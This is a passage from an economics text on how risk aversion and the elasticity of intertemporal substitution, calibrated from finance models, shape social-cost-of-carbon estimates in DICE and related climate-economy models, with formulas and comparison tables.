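| Slow-moving part and changing uncertainty | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
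| Slow-moving part and changing uncertainty | 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| US data, 1929–1998 | | | 6.3% | 0.9% |

The first row assumes a modest correlation between dividends and consumption. The fit in the fifth row depends on both the preferences and the growth process, because without x the same preferences produce almost no premium.

The evidence for x is the weak point. Bansal and Yaron concede that statistical tests on the available data can hardly distinguish their process from independent growth. The main reason to believe in x is that it explains share prices, and the case for γ = 10 depends on x. The long-run risk model also implies that claims to distant dividends should earn a higher premium than claims to near-term ones. Jules van Binsbergen, Michael Brandt and Ralph Koijen later found the opposite in the prices of such claims. This is awkward for climate economics, where most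 of the payoff is distant.

### Rare disasters

Robert Barro, a Harvard economist, explains the same returns with independent shocks, a few of which are catastrophic. The values that Epstein and colleagues list for this model include a 1.7 per cent chance each year of a collapse, such as a war or depression, that destroys between 15 and 73 per cent of consumption. The average loss is 29 per cent. The premium on a claim to consumption is then approximately

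γσ² + p × average of [b × ((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)],

where σ is the standard deviation of growth in normal years, p is the yearly chance of a disaster and b is the share of consumption lost. The term (1 − b)^(−γ) is the value of a dollar after the disaster compared with before. With γ = 4 and b = 0.29 it is 3.9.

The premium depends heavily on the few worst disasters. If every disaster destroyed exactly 29 per cent, the formula would give a premium of only 1.6 points. If one disaster in a hundred were as bad as the worst in the data, a loss of 73 per cent, that event would add 2.3 points, although it would happen only about once in 6,000 years. It adds this much because a dollar is worth 188 times as much after such a loss.

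Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, finds that γ between 3 and 4 is enough to match equity premia and safe returns. His calibrations imply that society would give up about 20 per cent of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters.

Both models match roughly the same market returns, one with γ = 10 and the other with γ = 4. For the gamble on 50 or 150, these values give certainty equivalents of 54 and 62. The value of γ that an economist infers from share returns therefore depends on the risks they assume investors face.

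### Is ψ above 1?

The finance models need a high ψ for several reasons. The table shows one of them: at ψ = 0.5, the safe return is 4.9 per cent, far above the observed rate. Another is how share prices respond to news about growth. In the long-run risk model, a rise in x changes the price of a claim to all future consumption, relative to current consumption, by

x × (1 − 1/ψ) / (1 − 0.997 × 0.979).

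If expected growth rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the price rises by 1.4 per cent when ψ = 1.5 and falls by 4.2 per cent when ψ = 0.5. Higher expected growth makes people want to spend more now, because they will be richer, but it also makes saving more rewarding. The second effect is larger, and the price rises, only when ψ is above 1. Similarly, when γ is above 1, greater uncertainty lowers the price only if ψ is above 1. Bansal and Yaron find in American data that low share prices, relative to dividends, tend to precede more volatile consumption. The direction of this relationship fits their argument, but it explains only about 5 per cent of the variation.

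Studies of consumption data estimate ψ more directly, by measuring how much consumption growth rises with each extra percentage point on the interest rate. Robert Hall's 1988 estimate was close to zero. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates from 169 studies, Tomáš Havránek found that researchers tend not to report negative or insignificant results, which raises the average published estimate. After correcting for this, he got about zero from national data and 0.3 to 0.4 from data on households that own financial assets, and judged values above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence.

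Bansal and Yaron reply that Hall's method underestimates ψ when uncertainty changes over time. People want to save more when uncertainty is high, which lowers the safe return without changing expected growth. These movements in the safe return flatten the fitted line. In Bansal and Yaron's calibration with γ = 10, changing uncertainty roughly doubles the variance of the safe return. This halves the slope, so Hall's method would give about 0.7 when the true value is 1.5. The bias could therefore explain an estimate of 0.7, but not one near zero.

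Estimates of ψ also depend on whose consumption an economist measures. Most households own few or no shares, and consumption is spread much more evenly than wealth. If wealthy shareholders have a high ψ and everyone else a low one, national consumption mostly reflects the low value, while investment and share prices reflect the high one. In 2003, Annette Vissing-Jørgensen and Orazio Attanasio used data on American shareholders and concluded that the shareholders' ψ is probably above 1. Havránek's corrected average for asset owners is much lower, so studying only shareholders does not settle the value of ψ. If the two groups do differ, a climate modeller has to choose which ψ to use. The shareholders' ψ better predicts how much the world will invest, but a planner who judges everyone's welfare has no obvious reason to prefer it.

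Hogan and Wagner try introspection instead and find that it helps little. Suppose consumption is certain to be $10,000 in this period and $20,000 in the next, and both periods count equally. How much extra consumption would you need in the next period to give up $1,000 now?

| ψ | Extra needed in the next period |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1,700 |
| 0.69 (DICE-2016) | $3,300 |
| 0.5 (DICE-2007) | $5,700 |
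| 0.1 | no amount is enough |

The last row makes it hard to believe that ψ is 0.1 for choices this large. The other three answers seem possible. Hogan and Wagner also quote a 2017 review of the evidence by Julian Thimme, who says the true value is "hard to say" but suggests 1.5 as a reasonable choice.

### Borrowing the numbers without the risks

Risk aversion should carry over from one risk to another, so if investors have γ = 10, it is reasonable to use γ = 10 for climate damage too, even in a model with steady growth. But γ = 10 fits market data only if growth has a slow-moving part like x. A modeller who thinks that growth shocks are independent has no market evidence for γ = 10, because it then implies an equity premium of only about 0.4 percentage points. A modeller who believes in rare disasters should use about 4.

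Climate models differ in how much of Bansal and Yaron's finance model they adopt. DSICE, which Cai, Judd and Lontzek present in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, comes closest to adopting all of it. Its productivity growth has a slow-moving component like the one in Bansal and Yaron's model. Jensen and Traeger (2012), in *Climate Policy and Growth Uncertainty*, use γ = 10 with yearly shocks of about 2.6 per cent, a figure they base "somewhat loosely" on a century of American data. In their main runs the shocks are independent. In another version, half of one part of the shock carries over to the next year, so about 3 per cent of it is left after five years, compared with 28 per cent in Bansal and Yaron's model. Jensen and Traeger would have preferred more persistence but found it too hard to compute.

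Other models have no growth risk, only uncertainty about damage or climate sensitivity. Leaving out growth risk also removes one source of the climate beta.

The pure rate of time preference (ρ) raises a similar problem, because finance researchers choose it together with γ and ψ. Hogan and Wagner point out that Yongyang Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek, in a 2016 study of tipping points, cite Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang in support of ψ = 1.5. But Pindyck and Wang used that value with ρ = 4.98 per cent and stressed that their data could not identify ψ and ρ separately. With growth of 2 per cent and ψ = 1.5, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $2 today at Pindyck and Wang's ρ, and about $60 at the 1.5 per cent in DICE. Combining ψ from finance with ρ from DICE gives the future more weight than either source does.

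### Paying to know sooner

Because γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 imply a preference for early news, Epstein and colleagues proposed testing these values by asking how strong it is. In their thought experiment, your consumption follows Bansal and Yaron's process forever. You can give up a fixed share of it, now and in every later month, to learn next month what all your later consumption will be. You cannot use the information to change your consumption.

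When ψ = 1 and uncertainty is constant, the largest share worth paying has an exact formula:

1 − exp[−½ (γ − 1) × β²σ² / (1 − β²) × (1 + (0.044β / (1 − 0.979β))²)].

With a monthly β of 0.998, σ of 0.0078 and γ = 10, it gives 27 per cent. The last bracket contains the effect of x, and equals 4.7. Without x it would be 1, and the share would be under 7 per cent. For other values of ψ, Epstein and colleagues solved the model numerically:

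| Growth process | γ | ψ | Share of consumption given up for early news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Barro's disasters | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Slow-moving part | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Slow-moving part and changing uncertainty | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Disasters whose probability drifts over time | 3 | 1 | 42% |

Lowering γ to 7.5 reduces the share only from 31 to 24 per cent. The same person would give up 57 per cent to remove the risk altogether. Epstein and colleagues find these shares implausible and ask why anyone should give up a quarter of lifetime consumption for information that has no use.

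One possible reply is that nobody has reliable intuitions about how much they would give up to resolve risk early. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki accept that the judgement is subjective, but note that economists already rely on thought experiments about gambles when they treat 10 as the upper limit for γ. Another reply is to accept the premium as a drawback of separating γ from ψ, as Epstein always has. The size of the premium then matters, and finance researchers had not calculated it.

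Changing the parameters does not help much. Setting ψ close to 1/γ makes the preference for early news almost disappear, but if γ is high enough to explain stock returns, ψ must then be far below 1, which makes the risk-free rate too high or too volatile. When Epstein and colleagues tried preferences that put extra weight on disappointing outcomes, the share of consumption people would give up for early news at least roughly doubled. Hogan and Wagner consider the result a serious puzzle but not a reason to abandon Epstein–Zin preferences.

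The test shows that persistent risk largely explains both the equity premium and the odd taste for early news. It allows γ = 10 to fit share returns, but it also makes the planner willing to give up a great deal to know sooner. A climate model with independent shocks has less of this problem, but the market evidence then no longer supports its γ.

### Should a planner copy investors?

Even if economists agreed on investors' γ and ψ, they could still disagree about whether a planner acting for future generations should use them. Cai, Judd and Lontzek argue that the planner should. Although climate risk has no direct connection with share returns, those returns are evidence of how much society will pay to reduce the risk to its consumption. On this view, a government that ignores this evidence treats its citizens as less cautious than they are. Jensen and Traeger add that the Epstein–Zin recursion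 satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, including consistency over time, and is therefore no less suitable for ethical judgements than expected utility.

Paul Kelleher, a philosopher, and Gernot Wagner object that this mixes up individual and social attitudes, because an investor's choices about her own wealth don't show how cautious a government should be on behalf of people who have no say. Stern's supporters make a similar argument about market discount rates. Hogan and Wagner conclude that Epstein–Zin preferences replace the argument about the right discount rate with one about the right ψ, and that an analyst cannot avoid ethical choices by calling the exercise calibration.

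The objection has more force for ψ than for γ. A planner who protects risk-averse people from risk is at least doing something they want for themselves. In a climate model, though, ψ also determines how much a dollar counts when it goes to a richer generation. In DICE-2007, people a century from now are about five times as rich as people today. A dollar to them adds 4 per cent as much wellbeing as a dollar today if ψ = 0.5, and 34 per cent as much if ψ = 1.5. The way shareholders respond to interest rates doesn't seem able to justify either figure as a judgement about fairness between generations.

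The ethical argument doesn't clearly favour separating the parameters, either. Some economists hold that a planner should treat people alike across places, dates and possible futures. Standard DICE does this by using a single φ. Anyone who accepts this principle should set γ = 1/ψ, whatever share prices suggest. Those who reject it need a moral reason to distinguish being poor through bad luck from being poor through being born early, and that reason cannot come from market data.

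### What the literature does

*Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) examines how economists treat time, inequality and risk in 515 studies with original SCC estimates. About 60 per cent of the studies from the 2000s reported results for more than one discount rate. More than half of those from 2015 to 2025 use only one (the introduction gives the share as "nearly half"), so their readers cannot see how much the estimates depend on that rate.

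The share of studies that give extra weight to damage that falls on poorer people dropped from almost 40 per cent of those published between 2000 and 2005 to under 5 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Most studies apply the utility curve to average world consumption, so they count a dollar lost today equally whether a rich or a poor person loses it, though they typically give less weight to a dollar lost by a richer future generation. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite work by Brian Prest and others in which giving extra weight to poorer people's losses raises the SCC by as much as eight times.

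They give no count for risk, but describe a common shortcut in which modellers average consumption over the possible futures and then apply the utility curve. For the gamble on 50 or 150 and the curve 10 − 300/c, this gives 7 points, the utility of a sure 100, instead of the expected utility of 6. The shortcut ignores risk aversion but keeps the dislike of uneven consumption over time, so in effect many modellers already separate γ from ψ, with γ set to 0.

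Studies with Epstein–Zin preferences have mostly taken ρ from DICE and ψ from finance. Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Wagner instead set ψ slightly below 1 in EZ-Climate, a model that prices carbon like a financial asset. The table gives each study's main values, with three finance models for comparison.

| Work | ρ | ψ | γ | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Yaron (finance) | 2.4% | 1.5 | 10 | Persistent growth, changing volatility |
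| Barro (finance) | 5.2% | 2 | 4 | Rare disasters |
| Pindyck and Wang (finance) | 5.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 | Catastrophes |
| DICE-2007 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 2 | None |
| DICE-2016 | 1.5% | 0.69 | 1.45 | None |
| Crost and Traeger | 1.5% | 1.5 | about 10 | Climate damage |
| Jensen and Traeger | 1.5% | 1.5 | 10 | Productivity growth |
| DSICE | 1.5% | 1.5 | 10 | Persistent growth, a tipping point |
| Cai, Lenton and Lontzek | 1.5% | 1.5 | 3.1 | Several tipping points |
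| EZ-Climate | 0.5% | 0.9 | 7 | Climate damage |
| Hogan and Wagner | 1.5% | 1.5 | 2 | Climate sensitivity |

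## How risk raises or lowers the carbon price

Risk aversion (γ) and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ) affect the SCC at several points, sometimes in opposite directions. Under recursive utility the SCC is still a ratio: the welfare that one more tonne of CO2 destroys, divided by the welfare that one more dollar of consumption adds today. Working the ratio out year by year gives

SCC = sum over future years of E[m × h].

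Here h is the consumption that the tonne destroys in a given year, and m is today's value of a dollar in that situation, which comes from multiplying the stochastic discount factors between now and then. The average of a product splits into two parts:

E[m × h] = E[m] × E[h] + covariance of m and h.

Risk can change the carbon price through the average harm from a tonne of emissions, the value of a sure future dollar, or the covariance between that harm and the value of an extra dollar. The covariance is positive if the tonne does most harm in the futures where people most need the money.

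### Uncertain warming and average harm

Suppose the same emissions will warm the world by either 2 °C or 4 °C, with equal odds. With the DICE-2023 damage function, the losses are 1.4 and 5.5 per cent of output, which average 3.5 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for a certain 3 °C. The average harm from one more tonne of emissions is also 11 per cent higher than at a certain 3 °C. That tonne does four times as much harm in the hotter world as in the cooler one, because it causes twice as much warming there and each bit of warming does twice as much damage.

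A planner with γ = 0 would also count this effect, since it comes only from averaging over a curve. ψ matters indirectly, because uncertainty about warming grows over the decades and, in a growing economy, a higher ψ gives later decades more weight.

The effect is much weaker for uncertainty about the carbon cycle. In *The risk-adjusted carbon price* (van den Bremer and van der Ploeg, 2021), damage fitted to published estimates rises with warming to the power 1.56. Warming rises with the extra carbon in the air to the power of only 0.64, because each further tonne traps less heat. The two powers multiply to 1.00, so damage is proportional to the extra carbon, and uncertainty about how much carbon will stay in the air adds nothing to the price.

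### Insurance against the hot world

People in the hot world are also poorer. If the losses of 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are permanent, a planner with γ = 10 values a dollar there 1.54 times as highly as in the cool world. This covariance adds another 13 per cent to the value of avoiding the tonne. At γ = 2 it adds less than 3 per cent. ψ does not affect the comparison, because both worlds are possible outcomes at the same date.

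The insurance motive is modest here because the losses are modest too. If the hot world lost 30 per cent of output instead, a planner with γ = 10 would value a dollar there about 31 times as highly, and the carbon price would depend almost entirely on that world.

### Saving for an uncertain future

Uncertain growth makes a sure future dollar more valuable. With independent yearly shocks, the discount rate for a sure payoff is

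ρ + g/ψ − ½γ(1 + 1/ψ)σ²,

where the last term is the precautionary one. With γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and σ = 2 per cent, it lowers the rate by a third of a percentage point, and a sure dollar a century away becomes about 40 per cent more valuable. With γ = 1/ψ = 2/3, it lowers the rate by only 0.02 points. A higher ψ shrinks the precautionary term slightly but shrinks the growth term, g/ψ, far more.

A planner who wants to leave more wealth to an uncertain future can build factories as well as cut emissions, so precaution does not automatically favour emission cuts. Jensen and Traeger split this precautionary motive into a prudence term and a pessimism term. The prudence term raises the value of capital and of cleaner air equally, so it does not affect the choice between them. The pessimism term, which gives extra weight to futures with low welfare, also affects both and mostly cancels. Under growth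 risk, their planner invests more at every ψ they try, but cuts emissions further only when ψ is low.

### Why the sign changes at ψ = 1

DICE treats damage as a share of output, so growth risk affects the amount of damage as well as the value of a dollar. In a simple example, consumption is 100 today and will be either 200 or 600 at a later date, with equal odds, and the planner gives the two dates equal weight. If the later date is a century away, average growth is 0.7 or 1.8 per cent a year. Some emissions will destroy 1 per cent of later consumption in either case. How much would the planner pay today to prevent them?

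A loss of 1 per cent in every outcome lowers the certainty equivalent (CE) by 1 per cent. The planner can therefore treat the gamble as a sure CE, and the answer in dollars is approximately

(CE / 100)^(1 − 1/ψ).

Consumption is either 200 or 600, four times the 50 or 150 in the earlier gamble, so CE is 300 for γ = 2 and 216 for γ = 10. Without risk, consumption would be 400.

| | Sure 400 | Risk, γ = 2 | Risk, γ = 10 |
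|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 1.5 | $1.59 | $1.44 | $1.29 |
| ψ = 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| ψ = 0.5 | $0.25 | $0.33 | $0.46 |

Growth risk affects the carbon price in the same way as slower growth. A poorer future has less output to damage, which lowers the price, but each dollar lost matters more, which raises it. The two effects cancel when ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, equals 1. Risk lowers the price when ψ is above 1 and raises it when ψ is below 1, and the change is larger when risk aversion, γ, is higher. ψ also has a large effect on the price apart from risk, so even with γ = 10 the price is higher at ψ = 1.5 than at ψ = 0.5.

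Jensen and Traeger derive the same power from their version of DICE, where each future year's contribution to the carbon price is proportional to output^(1 − 1/ψ). In their simulations, the effect of growth risk changes sign at a ψ of about 0.9 instead of 1, because the share of output that people consume also responds to growth. Cai reports the same pattern in DSICE when growth is the only risk.

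### When emission cuts pay off

In this example, emission cuts are bad insurance because preventing the damage saves $6 if people turn out rich but only $2 if they turn out poor. Moving the savings between the two futures while keeping the average at $4 shows how much this pattern lowers the value of the cuts. All the rows with risk use γ = 10.

| Loss if consumption is 200 | Loss if consumption is 600 | Price at ψ = 1.5 | Price at ψ = 0.5 |
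|---|---|---|---|
| No growth risk: $4 at a sure 400 | | $1.59 | $0.25 |
| $2 | $6 | $1.29 | $0.46 |
| $4 | $4 | $2.59 | $0.93 |
| $6 | $2 | $3.88 | $1.39 |

The carbon price is three times as high when damage is greatest in the poor future as when damage scales with income. At γ = 10, nearly all the value comes from the poor future, so the price is almost proportional to the loss in that future. At ψ = 1.5, growth risk lowers the price only in the row where damage scales with income.

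If faster warming tends to coincide with a weak economy, each dollar matters more, in proportion to γ, but there is also less output to damage. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg's adjustment for this correlation is therefore proportional to γ − 1, so it raises the carbon price when γ is above 1. They note that Derek Lemoine, who split the SCC into parts for uncertain warming, damage and growth, found the same condition. A correlation between high warming and high damage per degree also raises the price, an effect that does not depend on γ.

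### A formula for the risk-adjusted price

Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg prove these effects in one model with Epstein–Zin preferences. In its simplest form, their carbon price is

SCC = yearly harm per tonne / (r* + rate at which carbon leaves the air) × (1 + climate adjustments),

with

r* = ρ + g/ψ − g − ½γ(1 + 1/ψ)σ² + γσ².

The terms represent impatience, richer descendants, damage that grows with output, precaution, and the tendency of emission cuts to pay most in good times. Collecting them gives

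r* = ρ + (1/ψ − 1) × (g − ½γσ²).

The last bracket is the growth rate of the certainty equivalent, so the formula expresses the two-future example as a yearly rate. If ψ is above 1, faster growth lowers r*. With ρ = 1.5 per cent, g = 2 per cent and ψ = 1.5, r* is under 1 per cent without risk.

All three calibrations of the model use γ = 4.3 and σ = 12 per cent. Prices are in dollars per tonne of CO2 for 2015.

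| | Market returns, ψ = 0.67 | Market returns, ψ = 1.5 | Lower impatience, ψ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| SCC without risk | 4.1 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| Growth risk | +1.3 | −1.5 | +18.7 |
| Uncertain climate sensitivity | +0.4 | +0.4 | +4.7 |
| Uncertain damage | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.9 |
| Risk-adjusted SCC | 6.6 | 6.6 | 39.8 |

Growth risk raises the carbon price in one of the first two columns and lowers it in the other, yet the final price is the same because both calibrations match the same returns on shares and safe assets. Damage that scales with output behaves like a share in the whole economy, so preferences that give shares the same price also give the same carbon price. The sign of the risk effect therefore matters less than it seems if the modeller matches market returns, since the price without risk is hypothetical. It matters a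 great deal if the modeller changes ψ and leaves ρ alone, as most climate studies do.

The size of the growth-risk term is doubtful. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg take σ from share returns because output and share prices move together in their model, and they call this its most important drawback. Risk lowers r* by 1.6 percentage points in the first column, but would lower it by only 0.04 percentage points if σ were 2 per cent, which is closer to the variation in consumption.

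The proof also assumes that output is proportional to capital, that damage is a small share of output, and that uncertainty is small relative to the averages. It rules out tipping points, extremely fat tails, and learning about the climate. The simplest form also assumes that damage is proportional to carbon and that warming arrives without delay. A longer version drops those two assumptions and differs from a numerical solution by less than 2 per cent. Treating damage as small removes the insurance effect against a hot world, which depends on damage squared. Omitting that effect is reasonable with γ = 4.3 and losses of a few per cent, but would not be with γ = 10 and a chance of catastrophe.

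### Estimates of the climate beta

Dietz, Gollier and Kessler ran DICE many times with random parameters, using standard preferences, and found that the climate beta is positive. When productivity grows quickly, the world emits more, warms more and has more output to lose, so past emission cuts bring larger benefits. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity and damage lowers the beta, because a bad climate outcome makes people poorer while raising the benefits of those cuts. In their runs the growth effect was larger. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg report that the beta is close to 1 if damage is a share of output, and closer to 0 if damage doesn't depend on the size of the economy.

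An earlier study by Sandsmark and Vennemo found a negative beta, but it treated damage as the only uncertainty and did not let it grow with output. Estimates of beta therefore depend heavily on which risks a modeller includes. Barrage and Nordhaus chose a beta of 0.5, which lies between the values implied by the two damage assumptions.

A higher beta can raise or lower the SCC. If damage grows b per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in output, raising b from 0 to 1 adds the risk premium, γσ², to the discount rate, but also makes damage grow faster by g, the growth rate of output. With σ = 2 per cent, γ = 10 and g = 2 per cent, the premium is 0.4 points, which is less than g, so the SCC rises. With van den Bremer and van der Ploeg's premium of 6.4 points, it falls. The two-future example left out this growth effect by holding the average loss at $4.

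The beta also affects which market rate to use. Bilal and Stock (2025) note in *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* that the risk premium in stock returns is probably too large for emission cuts, and the premium in safe bond rates too small.

### Climate risk with ψ fixed at 1

A model with a more detailed climate can be solved exactly if ψ is fixed at 1. *Uncertainty in the Analytic Climate Economy* (Traeger, 2021) does this while allowing any γ. Growth risk then has no effect on the price, as in the middle row of the first table, and the whole risk adjustment comes from climate and damage risk. The model has explicit carbon and temperature equations, several energy sources, and persistent shocks, like the slow-moving growth component in Bansal and Yaron's model. The solution also requires shocks from a particular mathematical family that keeps the equations solvable.

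Uncertainty adds about 50 per cent to the SCC in his standard calibration. Most of this increase comes from uncertainty about temperature feedbacks, and very little from uncertainty about carbon flows. The carbon price rises because extra CO2 widens the range of possible temperatures, so each tonne adds to the risk. A risk that exists regardless of emissions, however large, lowers welfare but gives no reason to emit less. In the model by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, which sets both γ and ψ to 1 and leaves out the curvature of the climate system, uncertainty changes neither welfare nor policy.

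Traeger finds that risk makes discounting matter more, contrary to Martin Weitzman's suggestion that the possibility of catastrophe could make the argument over discounting redundant. Cutting ρ from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent raises the SCC from almost $150 to over $600 with risk, but only from roughly $100 to $160 without it. Extreme outcomes lie far in the future, so their effect on the SCC depends on the weight given to distant welfare.

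### Disasters and what γ adds to them

Warming may also cause sudden losses. Hambel, van den Bremer and Van Der Ploeg, in *A new way to price carbon*, give a rule simple enough to work out by hand. They start with ordinary damage:

- Each degree of warming costs 0.9 per cent of a world output of $115 trillion, or about $1 trillion a year.
- A tonne of CO2 warms the world by about 0.49 trillionths of a degree, so it costs 51 cents a year.
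- Dividing by a discount rate of 2 per cent (4 per cent less 2 per cent growth) gives an SCC of about $25.

They then add disasters such as storms, floods and fires. Each degree of warming raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 9.6 percentage points, and the average disaster destroys 1.5 per cent of the world's capital, which they value at $2,875 trillion in total. A tonne of emissions accounts for about $2 a year of these losses. Adjusting for risk aversion (γ = 5.35) raises this to $2.21 a year, and dividing by 2 per cent gives $110. A small precautionary cut in the discount rate brings the total to $139, and the risk of a tipping point brings it to $182.

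Hambel and colleagues describe the difference between $25 and $182 as a climate risk premium of 606 per cent. Risk aversion accounts for very little of it, adding about $9 of the $110 for disasters. The rest of the $110 is the average loss from events that the simple damage figure left out. Their technical paper, *Three Reasons to Price Carbon Under Uncertainty*, finds that the rule comes close to the numerical optimum when damage is small and temperature has little effect on disaster and tipping risks.

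Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen's *Discounting the Future* adds climate disasters to a fairly standard climate-economy model and reduces its solution to a single integral. It finds that Epstein–Zin preferences with ψ above 1, together with ambiguity aversion, give a much higher SCC than standard utility does. γ and ψ have the largest effect on the SCC. Part of the difference in SCC must come from discounting, because under standard utility a high γ also means a high discount rate.

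### Not knowing the odds

γ describes dislike of a gamble whose odds are known. Climate scientists often disagree about the odds themselves, for instance about how quickly the West Antarctic ice sheet will melt. Economists call the dislike of this second kind of uncertainty ambiguity aversion.

Suppose one climate model estimates the average harm from a tonne at $50, another estimates it at $150, and a planner considers them equally likely to be right. An expected-utility planner with no aversion to risk uses $100. An ambiguity-averse planner gives more weight to the worse model, and in the extreme case uses $150. Rezai and Van der Ploeg (2017) apply approaches ranging from expected utility to planning for the worst model in DICE. They find that pricing carbon remains the robust choice even when they allow for growing scepticism about climate science.

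Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) apply a similar approach to disagreement over the carbon cycle, the response of temperature and economic damage. Their method condenses many competing models into a few quantities that depend on the planner's aversion to uncertainty. According to Bilal and Stock, illustrative calibrations by Barnett and others, and by Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen, raise the SCC by more than 50 per cent. There is no obvious way to choose how ambiguity-averse society should be, or which models to admit. Under the most cautious rule, one very pessimistic model can determine the price, however little evidence supports that model.

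### Temperature risk in share prices

Ravi Bansal, Dana Kiku and Marcelo Ochoa looked for direct evidence of how people value climate risk. They added disasters triggered by high temperatures to the long-run risk model and estimated the social cost of carbon from how share prices respond to temperature. In their data, share prices tend to fall when long-run temperature rises, which suggests that investors expect warming to harm growth in the distant future.

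A fall in share prices after bad news about the future climate is easier to explain with Epstein–Zin preferences. In the model of *Green and Brown Assets* (2023), investors pay to insure against such news only if they care about long-run risk. Under expected utility, they do not trade this risk at all. Such a fall would therefore be evidence that γ exceeds 1/ψ, provided that the news does not also change near-term profits.

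The data are limited for this purpose because temperature and share prices have both drifted upwards for decades. A sample of less than a century contains few independent long-run movements, and other slow changes in the economy could explain the same pattern. Bilal and Stock similarly note that the effects of warming on output over horizons as long as the sample period cannot be estimated without extra assumptions. Investors may also have known or cared little about warming for much of the period.

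An economist who estimates an SCC by reading a fall in share prices relative to dividends as evidence of climate damage is also assuming that ψ is above 1. As in Bansal and Yaron's model, bad news about distant growth lowers share prices relative to dividends only under that condition.

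## The first Epstein–Zin versions of DICE

Whether risk raises or lowers the carbon price depends on which risks a model includes, and the first modellers to use Epstein–Zin preferences could include very few. Because the recursion runs through every situation that could follow, a computer has to trace each possible future to its end. In *Epstein-Zin utility in DICE*, Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2012) calculate that a version of DICE with 40 ten-year steps and only two possible outcomes per step has 2^40 futures, or about a trillion. Every team had to simplify something to avoid this, and its answer to the question in the paper's subtitle, "Is risk aversion irrelevant to climate policy?", depends largely on what it simplified.

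### Four dates and a small chance of catastrophe

When Ha-Duong and Treich wrote *Recursive Intergenerational Utility in Global Climate Risk Modeling* (1999), they knew of no earlier climate model with Epstein–Zin preferences. Their model has four dates thirty years apart, from 1990 to 2080, and two possible outcomes. There is a 5 per cent chance that warming permanently lowers productivity, by 10 per cent at 1 °C and 40 per cent at 2 °C, since the loss grows with the square of the warming. Otherwise, warming raises productivity slightly, by about 2 per cent at 2 °C. They set this gain so that the average damage is exactly zero, so only risk aversion can justify any action.

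The planner's one tool is a tax on energy. A tax that doubles the price of energy halves its use and costs 2.8 per cent of output. The table shows the best tax today in a scenario with moderate growth and a pure rate of time preference (ρ) of 1 per cent:

| | γ = 1.3 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0.5 | 0% | 15% |
| ψ = 0.77 | 17% | 72% |

Under standard expected utility, γ equals 1/ψ, so a modeller could reach only two of these cells, the 15 per cent and the 17 per cent. These taxes are close because two large effects cancel. Increasing γ from 1.3 to 2 at the higher ψ raises the tax from 17 to 72 per cent, and then lowering ψ to 0.5 reduces it to 15 per cent. Comparing only the two expected-utility cells would therefore make it look as if preferences hardly matter.

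A lower ψ acts much like a higher discount rate. At γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5, halving ρ raises the tax from 15 to 77 per cent, about as much as raising ψ to 0.77 does. But the two are not interchangeable when the risk is large, because discounting depends only on the date, whereas the effect of ψ depends on how rich each generation is, and in the bad outcome later generations may not be richer.

The tax also depends on when the planner learns which outcome is coming. In a scenario with faster population growth and γ = 1.3, the best tax today is 29 per cent if the planner learns in 2080 and zero if the planner learns in 2050, because a planner who will learn earlier can wait and react.

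In *Risk aversion, intergenerational equity and climate change* (2004), Ha-Duong and Treich use theory and simulation to support the same pattern, in which a higher γ and a higher ψ both call for deeper emission cuts. They urge extreme care in drawing policy advice from such a small model.

### Uncertain damage in DICE-2007

Crost and Traeger used a model much closer to DICE. They kept the economy of DICE-2007, ran it in yearly steps without a final date, and simplified the climate so that carbon leaves the air at a preset rate and temperature responds immediately to the carbon that remains. They compared DICE's original preferences (γ = 2, ψ = 0.5) with Vissing-Jørgensen and Attanasio's estimates from financial data (γ = 9.5, ψ = 1.5).

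The second pair fits both interest rates and risk premia better. With 2 per cent growth, the Ramsey rule gives a safe return of 2.8 per cent instead of 5.5, much closer to the observed rate, while a high γ can still account for risk premia. Switching to this pair raises the carbon tax by about 70 per cent at the start of the century and 25 per cent at the end. In the first decade, the tax is roughly $27 per tonne of CO2 instead of $16 (converted).

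Almost none of the increase comes from risk aversion. Crost and Traeger tried values of γ from 0 to 50 with climate sensitivity uncertain. The results for 0, 2 and 9.5 hardly differ, and only γ = 50 changes policy noticeably. The uncertainty matters more, adding $5 to $11 per tonne with the original preferences and $10 to $14 with the new ones (converted). Most of this comes from averaging over nonlinear equations, which does not depend on γ. Crost and Traeger advise modellers who must use a single number for both preferences to base it on intertemporal substitution rather than risk aversion.

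Risk aversion, γ, probably matters little in these models because of how they treat uncertainty. They draw a new climate sensitivity every year, so an average year can follow a very hot one. Suppose a bad draw destroys 5 per cent of one year's output. If that year accounts for about 1 per cent of the planner's long-run welfare, welfare falls by 0.05 per cent, and with γ = 10 a dollar becomes only about half a per cent more valuable. In reality, climate sensitivity is fixed but unknown, so if it is high, the world would stay hot.

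Crost and Traeger also made damage uncertain. DICE-2007 divides output by 1 + 0.00284 × T², where T is warming in °C. They varied the coefficient 0.00284, which sets the level of damage at every temperature, and separately the exponent 2, which sets how steeply damage rises with temperature. The standard deviation is 0.0013 for the coefficient and 0.35 for the exponent. The table gives the average share of output lost when each number is equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below its central value.

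| | Average loss at 3 °C | Average loss at 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers known | 2.49% | 6.63% |
| Uncertain level | 2.48% | 6.54% |
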